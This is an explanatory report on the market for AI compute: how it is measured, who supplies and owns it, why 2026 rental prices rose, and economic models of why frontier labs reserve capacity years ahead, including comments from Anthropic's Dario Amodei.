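# The Race for AI Compute: Scarcity, Advance Reservations and the Buildout of New Capacity

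## What AI compute is, how it is measured and who sells it

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to run the calculations that train and operate AI models. The world's stock of it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Despite this growth, the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026, even for the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

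The obvious explanation is that demand grew even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens (the fragments of words that AI models read and write) appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. But the biggest AI developers reserve capacity one to several years before they use it, so a high rent might mean that they are short of chips now, or that they expect to be short later and are reserving early.

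### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training means finding good values for them. A program gives the model a stretch of text, checks how well the model predicted the next piece, adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can run in parallel, so a chip that does thousands of calculations at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), on an iPad would take about 400,000 years.

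Inference means running the finished model for users. The model's numbers no longer change, and the chips use them to process a request and produce the answer one token at a time. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but there are a great many answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has around a billion users. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots, up to fifteen times as many according to Nvidia, which profits from demand for chips.

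The same chips can serve users and run research, so a developer with a fixed number of them has to divide them between the two. Serving customers earns money today, but research may produce the model that keeps those customers next year. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research had the larger share, and most of that research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

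Compute can't always be switched between training and inference. A large training run needs many thousands of chips wired closely together, usually on one site, whereas a developer can spread inference over many smaller sites, which can be far from users.

### Four ways to measure compute

Chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars are all in common use, and they give different answers.

A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so compute is often measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare every chip with the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations*. Google's TPUv7 can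 do about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Suppose a company buys 100,000 H100s, and later buys 100,000 B300s, a more recent Nvidia chip. With the speeds, power ratings and prices that Epoch AI uses, the two purchases compare like this:

| Measure | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 B300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| H100e | 100,000 | about 253,000 | 2.5 |
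| Power rating of the chips | 70 megawatts | 140 megawatts | 2 |
| Price of the chips | $2.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 1.7 |

As fleets move to newer chips, their computing capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) grows faster than their power capacity in gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because their owners moved to more efficient chips. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over 2024 and 2025, tripling each year, while Epoch AI estimates that its capacity in H100e quadrupled each year.

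The gap is about to get wider. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, works out at about 8.8 H100e, and Nvidia says that 100 megawatts will run 40,000 of them. That comes to some 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt, against fewer than 600,000 for the H100 with ordinary overheads. (Nvidia's number assumes a data centre built to Nvidia's own design, so it is probably flattering.)

A gigawatt of capacity is the most power a site can draw at any moment, not the amount of energy it uses. That power runs the chips, the rest of the servers, the network equipment and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates a site's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses, or 2.44 in all. A data centre that draws one gigawatt therefore has about 0.4 gigawatts of chips. A later Epoch AI estimate, which uses a similar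 multiplier, found that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, of which the chips alone would account for about 12. Some figures count only the computing equipment and not the cooling, which makes a site look at least a sixth smaller.

Dollar figures pose a different problem because buyers can pay very different amounts for similar computing power. According to Epoch AI's table, Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7 and Nvidia's customers pay $43,000 for a B300, although the two chips are close in H100e. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, and Google's figure excludes its own design work. Chip prices also exclude the servers, the network and the building.

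Of the four measures, H100e is the best for estimating how much computing the world can do, but it is based on peak speeds from specification sheets. The H200, an upgrade of the H100, counts as one H100e because it has the same 8-bit speed. It also has much more memory (141 gigabytes against 80), and renters pay more for that memory. Sellers quote rents per GPU-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour ("GPU" stands for graphics processing unit, a name from the chips' origins in video games). In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 per GPU-hour and an H200 for $4.56, according to figures from the compute trading platform Ornn in a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

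Memory and the links between chips matter most for inference. In a November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If that is right, the supply of the capacity many users want grew even faster than H100e counts suggest, which makes it harder to attribute the rise in rental prices to slow supply growth.

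### Stock, additions and the wait for power

The stock of AI compute is all that exists at a given date, and additions are what arrives during a period. The stock keeps growing even in a quarter when additions fall. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024.

If the stock of AI compute triples in a year, the amount added is twice the starting stock. Additions exceed the starting stock whenever the stock more than doubles. This ignores chips that owners retire, which are few compared with the new ones.

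A chip is delivered when the seller has shipped it and operational when it runs in a powered data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how large the gap between the two can be. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Nobody outside the companies knows the true delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale before the chips reach a cloud company, which would lengthen the delay between sale and operation.

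Because the industry is growing so fast, the latest quarter's deliveries are a large part of everything ever made, and a three-month delay takes a fifth off the total. All of these counts are estimates, and in most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales the upper end is about twice the lower end.

### From the factory to the lab

The supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips account for much of the rest, and AMD and China's Huawei sell smaller amounts.

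Chip designers generally send files describing a chip's layout to a separate factory, or fab, which makes the chip, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. For AI chips, the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC of Taiwan. Google also uses an intermediary, the American chip company Broadcom, which works out the physical design of Google's TPU, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the machines that hold Nvidia's chips.

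AI chips need data centres with a large supply of electricity. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 linked chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Companies therefore have to build where they can get enough electricity. Construction can take about two years, as at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, although xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. A company can't use extra chips without a powered building to put them in, so a shortage of chips, electricity or buildings can limit the supply of compute.

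The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, own most of the finished capacity. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The neoclouds rank behind them. These are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

The users at the end of the chain are the frontier labs, which develop the most advanced AI. They are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' fleets but have to share them with other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. SpaceXAI runs its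 own data centres and now rents some of them out.

The roles overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's compute, develops its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, another competitor. The five labs together probably had less than half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so chip rental prices also depend on many other buyers.

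One way for a lab to get compute is to buy chips and house them itself. This takes the longest and needs the most money upfront, but the lab keeps the chips. Another is to reserve a set amount of capacity from a cloud company for months or years, sometimes before the data centre exists. Anthropic has a contract of this kind for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, at up to $15 billion a year.

A customer can also rent chips by the hour, "on demand", and stop at any time. It then pays the going rate and has no guarantee that chips will be available. Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from 1 October 2026, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

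The frontier labs mostly build or reserve, at prices they seldom publish, while a large part of the published rents describes shorter rentals. That mismatch is one reason why the puzzle of 2026 does not have a quick answer. It breaks down into three questions:

- Why do labs commit to compute one to several years before they use it? People often call this an arms race, meaning that each side builds up because its rivals do, beyond what its own needs would justify. Whether that name fits depends on the labs' reasons.
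- Do the published indices of rental prices measure scarcity, or do they mostly measure the small part of the market that is easy to see?
- Will the capacity added over the next year exceed all that exists today? In other words, will the stock more than double? The answer could be yes in H100e and no in gigawatts, or yes for chips delivered and no for chips running.

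## Economic theory: why a lab would commit before it knows its needs

A large data centre can take two years to build, so a lab that wants compute in 2028 has to order much of it in 2026, before it knows how many customers it will have or how good its models will be. This lead time explains why labs order early but not how much they order, and the amount separates sensible planning from an arms race. Economists have studied the same problem in other industries, and four of their explanations could apply to compute. A lab may be guarding against a shortfall, trying to weaken a rival, ordering more than it needs because it expects to get only part of its order, or racing for a prize that goes mostly to the winner.

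### Ordering before demand is known

The simplest explanation applies even to a lab with no rivals. A newspaper seller has to buy papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worth little by evening, and the seller loses a sale whenever a customer finds the stand empty. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, which *The Newsvendor Problem* traces to Edgeworth in 1888.

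The solution comes from asking whether one more unit is worth buying, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* does. Call the profit lost on each unit short Cu, and the money lost on each unit left over Co. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand turns out to be Q units or fewer. If the seller already has Q units, the next one sells with probability 1 − F(Q) and earns Cu, and it goes unsold with probability F(Q) and loses Co. It is worth buying as long as

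(1 − F(Q)) × Cu > F(Q) × Co

and the two sides are equal when

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

In other words, the buyer should order up to that percentile of its demand forecast. In one of the MIT examples, a gift shop buys an ornament for $55, sells it for $80 and sells leftovers for $40. Cu is $25 and Co is $15, so the ratio is 0.625. The shop expects to sell between five and eight ornaments, and seven is the smallest order that covers demand at least 62.5% of the time. The expected profit is $142 on six ornaments, $149 on seven and $144 on eight. Ordering one too many or one too few lowers expected profit by less than 5%, so a lab that seems to have bought somewhat too much compute may not have made much of a mistake.

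Suppose a gigawatt of compute rents for $12 billion a year and earns a lab $30 billion a year in revenue. These numbers are illustrative and ignore the lab's other costs. Each gigawatt the lab is short costs it $18 billion in lost profit, and each unused gigawatt costs it $12 billion in rent. The ratio is 18/(18 + 12), or 0.60. If the lab can sublet idle capacity and get half the rent back, an unused gigawatt costs only $6 billion and the ratio rises to 18/(18 + 6), or 0.75.

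That is for a one-year contract. Labs often reserve for several years on take-or-pay terms, under which they pay whether or not they use the capacity, and this makes the two kinds of mistake unequal. A lab that buys too little can order more, and the shortage ends when the new capacity arrives. A lab that buys too much is stuck until the contract runs out. If new capacity takes L years to arrive, the contract lasts T years and demand stays where it first turns out to be, the ratio becomes

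(L × Cu) / (L × Cu + T × Co).

With a three-year contract and a one-year wait, that is 18/(18 + 36), or 0.33.

The risk of bankruptcy, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has warned about, pushes the number down further. Suppose a lab is worth $600 billion as a going concern, and each unused gigawatt adds two percentage points to the chance that it fails. The expected cost of an unused gigawatt then rises by $12 billion. The table applies all this to a lab whose forecast is a bell curve centred on 5 gigawatts, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

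| Terms | Loss per gigawatt short | Loss per gigawatt unused | Percentile | Gigawatts to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, no subletting | $18 billion | $12 billion | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| One year, half the rent recovered | $18 billion | $6 billion | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| Three years, one-year wait for more | $18 billion | $36 billion | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| Three years, two-year wait for more | $36 billion | $36 billion | 0.50 | 5.0 |
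| Three years, one-year wait, risk of bankruptcy | $18 billion | $48 billion | 0.27 | 4.1 |

The same forecast can justify reserving anything from 4.1 to 6.0 gigawatts, depending on the contract, so an outsider who sees only the size of a reservation can't tell whether the lab was reckless.

Several things change these numbers. Growth in demand helps a lab that has bought too much. If its users catch up with the order after a year, it pays for one idle year instead of three, and the ratio goes back to 0.60. Subletting helps less than it seems to, because a lab may have spare capacity when AI is selling badly everywhere and nobody wants to rent it. Shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so lenders and landlords bear part of the cost of a failure. Shareholders may therefore prefer a bigger order than the last row suggests.

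The short-term rental market matters most. If a lab could always rent an extra gigawatt at the last minute for $16 billion a year, being short would cost it only the $4 billion difference. The ratio for a one-year contract would fall to 4/16, or 0.25, and the lab would reserve little in advance. If the last-minute price were $24 billion, the ratio would be 0.50. High on-demand prices, or on-demand capacity that keeps selling out, should therefore push labs to reserve early, which leaves even less capacity available on demand.

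On this account, labs should reserve more when their profit on each gigawatt rises, when construction slows down and when short-term rents go up. They should care about their rivals' purchases only if those change prices, availability or their own sales. They should also often have spare capacity, because a lab that buys up to the 60th percentile of demand has enough or too much in six cases out of ten.

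### Capacity as a weapon

Buying compute might also hurt a rival. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can keep a newcomer out by holding so much capacity that the newcomer couldn't make a profit. Capacity works for this partly because a factory is harder to undo than a price cut. Spence also thought that some of the capacity could stand idle until someone tried to enter.

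Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked how an established firm's actions before a newcomer enters affect what the newcomer expects to happen afterwards. In the resulting model, as described in *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from Athens University of Economics and Business (AUEB), the established firm builds capacity, the newcomer decides whether to enter, and then the firms choose how much to produce. Because the established firm has already paid for its capacity, it pays only the running cost of each further unit. It will therefore produce more than a firm that still has to pay for capacity, and the newcomer can anticipate this.

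Beyond a certain size, extra capacity doesn't deter a newcomer. At that size, the established firm wouldn't want to use all its capacity even if the newcomer entered, because flooding the market would hurt its own profits, and the newcomer knows this. So in Dixit's model the established firm never leaves capacity idle, and it can deter rivals only with capacity it would use.

This reverses one of the newsvendor model's conclusions. Take-or-pay terms are a burden to a lab that is only guarding against a shortfall, but they make the threat believable. A lab that has to pay for its chips anyway loses little by serving one more customer at a low price, and its rivals know that it can't get out of the contract.

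Later economists found conditions under which idle capacity makes sense after all. According to the AUEB notes, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed in 1985 that it can when the shape of demand makes each firm expand in response to the other's expansion. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues, 2000) found that when firms need time to build and then compete on price, an established firm may hold idle capacity if it has kept a rival out. The building delay in this model fits compute fairly well.

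Reserving compute can hurt rivals in one way that the models leave out. In Dixit's model, a newcomer can always build capacity at the going cost. When chips and powered buildings are short, a gigawatt that one lab reserves is unavailable to another for a year or two. But the seller can charge for keeping that capacity from rivals. And because labs are only some of the buyers, one lab would have to buy an enormous amount to leave another short.

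Long contracts can also protect sellers from new competitors. The AUEB notes and Ellison's MIT lecture *Strategic Investment* both describe a 1987 model by Aghion and Bolton in which a seller signs up its customer before a possible competitor appears. The customer values the product at 1 and agrees to pay 3/4, or a penalty of 1/2 for leaving. A new seller then has to set its price low enough to make up for the penalty, and the chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The customer expects to do as well as it would have without the contract. A cloud company could benefit from a long take-or-pay contract in the same way, because a newer, cheaper rival would find it hard to win the lab's business.

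A lab might also commit early to get ahead of a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology. If adopting first brings a big advantage, each firm tries to move just before the other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until the added cost of hurrying leaves the first firm no better off than the second. This result does not hold in general for more than two firms. If the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together. On this theory, a lab would hurry to reserve compute only if being early gave it a lasting advantage, such as customers who don't switch.

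There is little sign that firms in other industries built excess capacity ahead of time to keep rivals out. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, looked at 38 chemical products and found that established firms rarely did this and that they invested in much the same way as newcomers. The chemical industry moved far more slowly than AI does, but it had the expensive, long-lived plants that the theory requires.

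### When buyers order more than they need

A shortage can distort orders even when buyers have no wish to hurt each other. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, called this the rationing game. In their model, several identical shops order a product from one manufacturer before anyone knows how much it can make. If orders exceed output, each shop gets a share in proportion to its order. Lee and colleagues proved that every shop then orders at least as much as the newsvendor rule suggests, and in general more.

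For example, two labs each need 10 units, and the supplier has 12 to divide in proportion to their orders. If both order 10, each gets 6. If one orders 20, it gets 8 and the other gets 4. The other lab expects this and also orders 20, so each gets 6 again. Neither has gained, but the supplier now has orders for 40 units when the real need is 20. The risk that supply turns out to be plentiful discourages this over-ordering, because each lab would then have to take 20 units and could use only 10.

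The same thing can happen at each step of a supply chain. A lab pads its request to a cloud company, the cloud company pads its order to Nvidia, and Nvidia pads its order to TSMC. A lab that asks three cloud companies for the same gigawatt makes demand look even larger.

Orders can give a misleading picture of demand even when buyers don't pad them. In another model by Lee and colleagues, a shop sees a jump in sales and takes it partly as a sign of more to come, so it orders enough to cover both the jump and the higher forecast. The longer it waits for deliveries, the more future demand it has to cover and the more it overreacts. If 80% of any change in demand carries over to the next period, their formula gives a variance of orders about 1.6 times the variance of sales when deliveries are immediate, and about 5 times when they take four periods. Chips and data centres have long waits, so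 orders should swing much more than real use does, in both directions.

*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined order padding in practice, using records of 3,251 products over 1,370 days from a supplier with 73 stores. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up private stocks, which raised the study's measures of distortion by a modest 6% to 19%. This may be a poor guide to compute, because stores can keep extra goods, while unused chip time is lost and buyers can hoard only the right to future hours.

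Padding orders depends on being able to cancel them at little cost. Lee and colleagues blamed free returns and generous cancellation policies, and described some remedies. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to buy. Other buyers shared the risk by reserving the supplier's capacity well in advance. Take-or-pay reservations are a similar remedy, so a lab that signs one probably expects to need the capacity. An option, a letter of intent or a headline figure that the buyer can later reduce is much weaker evidence of expected need.

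General Motors dealt with shortages by allotting cars to dealers according to their past sales, so dealers gained nothing by padding their orders. But this rule gives buyers a reason to buy early, since this year's purchases decide next year's share. If cloud companies favour their biggest existing customers when capacity is short, a lab might take more than it needs now to protect its share of future capacity.

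### Models of an AI race

Most recent economic models of AI competition are about how fast firms develop or release AI systems, and are only loosely related to buying chips.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players that can deploy a very powerful AI. Whoever deploys first gets most of its value V, and the other gets a share S. Deployment costs the leader I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players suffer the same loss D. Since D hits a player whether it leads or follows, it drops out of the comparison between the two, and it pays to go first whenever V is above

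I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger one doesn't slow the race. Over a range of values, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

The argument fails for chip purchases, because the loss from buying too much compute is not shared. A lab that can't pay its rent goes bankrupt alone, and its rivals may pick up its customers and its chips. Each buyer therefore has to weigh that risk, which does slow it down. The result also depends on S being close to zero. If the follower keeps 40% of the market, the threshold is five times as high as when it keeps nothing, and at 50% no value is high enough to make going first worthwhile. Several labs now sell similar models, so S is probably not close to zero in the current market. Tan's case assumes a future AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, and a lab that expects such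 an AI might pay a lot for compute now.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop, while the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises. Each firm earns more from its own progress and less when the other progresses. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends between two points. The lower is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start, and the upper is where it would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. In one example, where customers ignore which firm is ahead, both points are at about 1.0 on the model's scale. With customers who respond fairly strongly to a lead, the lower point is about 1.9 and the upper about 3.5, so rivalry can take the race a good deal further. If the firms can't see each other well, or suspect each other of never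 stopping, they may race until disaster comes.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also slow down and speed up again, and safety research advances at a steady rate. Among the kind of outcomes the paper mainly studies, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Neither paper's baseline model includes a cost of development. That is a reasonable way to isolate the role of danger, but it means these models can't show how much compute a lab should buy.

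*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that a firm's risk-taking does to others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest comes from wanting to beat a rival, so the split helps in judging whether "arms race" is the right name. But the paper fixes the share of effort that goes to research, so its firms can't respond to a rival by buying more chips.

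*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) deals more directly with spending. It applies a model of people competing for jobs through education to firms that "educate" their AI. Under a wide range of assumptions, firms invest as much as they can afford and have a reason to overinvest to stay ahead. As evidence, it cites about $700 billion of AI spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned for 2026, and Google's plan to spend $185 billion after a 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. This is the closest thing in the literature to a model of an arms race in compute. The evidence is thin, though, because a firm with very profitable projects would also spend all it could raise.

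Two other models point the opposite way. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand compute than competing developers, because it keeps more of the profit. If that is right, rivalry restrains the buildout. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats model releases as a game in which two firms try to overtake each other. When a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of the industry's annual revenue, the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. At a cost of 0.6%, a planner acting for society would release six times a year, against four under competition. So competition in that model produces too few releases, even though the lead changes often.

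The models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about the prize for winning. Firms overspend to win when the winner takes nearly everything, but when customers can switch every few months, a lead is worth only a few months' extra sales.

### The value of waiting

An older theory implies that labs should hold back. When an investment is hard to reverse and the future is uncertain, waiting is valuable because the investor can learn more before committing. Tan credits this idea to Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 work and to Weeds, who showed in 2002 that rivals may both hold back if the uncertainty is great enough.

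Suppose a lab is considering the gigawatt that costs $12 billion a year. It thinks demand is equally likely to be strong, in which case the gigawatt earns $30 billion a year, or weak, in which case it earns nothing. If the lab commits now for two years, it pays $24 billion and expects to earn half of $60 billion, for a profit of $6 billion. It does better to wait a year and rent for the second year only if demand turns out to be strong, because its expected profit is then half of $18 billion, or $9 billion.

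This holds only if the gigawatt is still available next year at the same price. Committing now is better if next year's price is above $18 billion, or if the lab has less than a two-thirds chance of finding any capacity. A lab that expects a shortage therefore has a good reason to commit early, even if it isn't trying to beat a rival. But if many labs reason this way, their early reservations cause the shortage they feared.

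The prospect of better chips makes waiting more valuable. A lab that signs a multi-year contract for today's chips may pay more per calculation than a competitor that signs a year later, unless its contract lets it switch to newer chips.

When firms can add capacity repeatedly, uncertainty may even end the race. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, the only stable outcome is that both invest together, at the date that is best for society. Otherwise they invest at the wrong time, though often without wasting their profits on the race. Demand for AI is hard to predict, which gives labs a reason to wait. Since they commit early anyway, something else must outweigh that reason. Either an expected shortage or a belief that being first is worth a great deal would be enough.

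### Telling an arms race from a shortage

Four kinds of evidence could show whether labs are buying compute because their rivals do, beyond their own needs.

| Evidence | Ordinary competition for a scarce input | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| A rival buys more, and the lab's own prospects stay the same | The price rises and the lab buys the same amount or less | The lab buys more |
| Reserved capacity is idle | The lab tries to fill it and cuts its next order | The lab keeps reserving |
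| Another company offers to take over spare capacity | The lab sublets it, even to a rival | The lab refuses, even at a good price |
| The price of capacity | At most what the capacity will earn the lab | More than that |

The most direct test of whether labs are in an arms race is how they respond to rivals' purchases. Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes if each firm does less when the other does more, and strategic complements if each does more when the other does more. An arms race needs complements. According to Ellison's lecture notes, models in which firms compete on quantity usually have substitutes, so a big purchase by one firm in these models makes its rivals cut back. A lab could therefore use compute as a weapon without starting an arms race, because its rivals would retreat.

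*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) found that in concentrated industries, established firms invested more after a newcomer entered but less when another established firm expanded. If AI labs behaved the same way, the leading labs would speed up their investment when a new competitor appeared and slow it when another leading lab expanded.

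Labs' purchases will tend to rise together even without an arms race, because all labs see the same growth in demand for AI. To separate the two causes, researchers would need an event that changed only one lab's purchases, such as a delayed building or a failed fundraising round, and would then look at what the others did. A lab that hears of a rival's purchase may also bring forward an order it was going to place anyway, for fear that nothing will be left, so only a larger total over several years would point to an arms race.

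Idle capacity is weak evidence that a lab has reserved too much. A newsvendor with a critical ratio of 0.60 has some left over more often than not, even when it orders the optimal amount. Labs also rarely leave chips switched off, because researchers can always run more experiments. Any surplus would go to low-value work, which outsiders can't see. Much stronger evidence would be a lab that keeps signing new reservations while it can't find good uses for the old ones.

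Resale is easier to observe. SpaceX's deal to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with hoarding compute to keep it from rivals. A refusal to sublet would be harder to interpret, because some contracts may forbid subletting and a lab may not want outsiders using machines that hold its models.

The amount a lab would pay for one more gigawatt is the measure closest to the definition of an arms race, but it is the hardest to estimate. A loss doesn't show that a lab has overpaid, since this year's research may bring in revenue for years. One could compare what labs and other companies pay for the same chips, on the same terms and at the same date. If labs pay more but also earn more per GPU-hour, the higher price needs no special explanation. If they pay more without earning more, either they expect their research to bring in revenue later or they are paying to stay ahead of each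 other.

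## What lab executives say about planning compute ahead

Executives at the frontier labs say they reserve compute early because new data centres take a year or two to build and they expect demand for their models to multiply in the meantime. They usually say this while raising money, selling shares or fighting a lawsuit, so it helps to compare their words with what their companies did.

### What a lab uses compute for

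Large training runs give labs the clearest reason to secure computing capacity in advance. Each chip works on a small piece of the model or the data, and after every step the chips have to exchange results before any of them can go on. One slow chip or cable holds up all the others, so a lab can't put a run together from spare machines in different cities. Engineers have to build and test a fast network for that particular set of chips before starting a run that may last months. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes, and the software would have to recover each time without losing much work.

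The start date also depends on the chip. New generations often need different racks, cooling and power supplies, and engineers tune the training software to a chip's memory and network. A lab that wants to train on a chip due in 2027 therefore has to choose the site and the rough size of the cluster in 2026. If the chip or the building is late, the lab waits or uses older hardware.

But final training runs take up a fairly small part of a lab's compute. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if experiments took most of its research compute, as they had in 2024, final runs used less than a quarter of the total. According to Epoch AI, a million H100e could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) at once, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Newer models need much bigger runs, but it still seems unlikely that labs reserve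 compute mainly for final runs.

Labs have to reserve compute for experiments and customers early only because capacity takes so long to build and may sell out. Neither use requires a particular cluster on a particular date.

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained how customers and research compete for a lab's compute. A lab chooses its total compute first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes $50 billion. If demand is lower than the lab expected, the spare chips go to research and the profit shrinks or becomes a loss. If demand is higher, research gets less compute and the profit grows. On this account,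 a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, and a lab that has bought too much compute will still have its chips in use.

### Amodei's case for caution

Amodei had been calling the problem a "cone of uncertainty" since late 2025, when he was presenting Anthropic as more careful than its competitors. In the February interview he illustrated it with Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve), which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion a year later and $9 to $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year after that. Because of the one-to-two-year wait, Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute to have in 2027. If it ordered $1 trillion worth a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could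 save the company from bankruptcy.

Taken literally, that example is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes a lab spends all its expected revenue on compute and leaves itself no margin. In Amodei's own simplified example, compute costs two-thirds of revenue, so a lab expecting $1 trillion in revenue would order $667 billion of compute and could survive a 20% shortfall. The main danger is misjudging the growth rate, because the error compounds over two years.

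The table shows this for a lab with $10 billion of revenue that orders two years ahead. The lab keeps half its compute for research when demand meets or exceeds the plan, earns $1.50 for each dollar of compute when demand is high enough, and has no other costs.

| Actual growth per year | Demand after two years | Yearly result if it ordered for fivefold growth | Yearly result if it ordered for tenfold growth |
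|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $90 billion | −$77 billion | −$577 billion |
| Fivefold | $250 billion | +$83 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold | $1,000 billion | +$83 billion | +$333 billion |

The bigger order earns $250 billion a year more than the smaller one if growth is tenfold, and $500 billion a year less if it isn't. It is the better bet only if the lab thinks the chance of tenfold growth is above two-thirds, which matches the newsvendor rule. This threshold leaves out the cost of bankruptcy and the fact that a lab that ordered too little could move some research chips over to customers. Both favor the smaller order.

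Patel pressed Amodei on an apparent contradiction. Amodei expected AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and such systems ought to be worth trillions of dollars. Why not buy as much compute as possible? Amodei answered that he was much surer of the technology than of how fast the money would follow, which might take one or two years after that, or even five. New drugs need trials, and big companies need time to change how they work. Being a year early with an order that size would be ruinous. (He also pointed out that nobody could produce $10 trillion worth of compute by mid-2027.)

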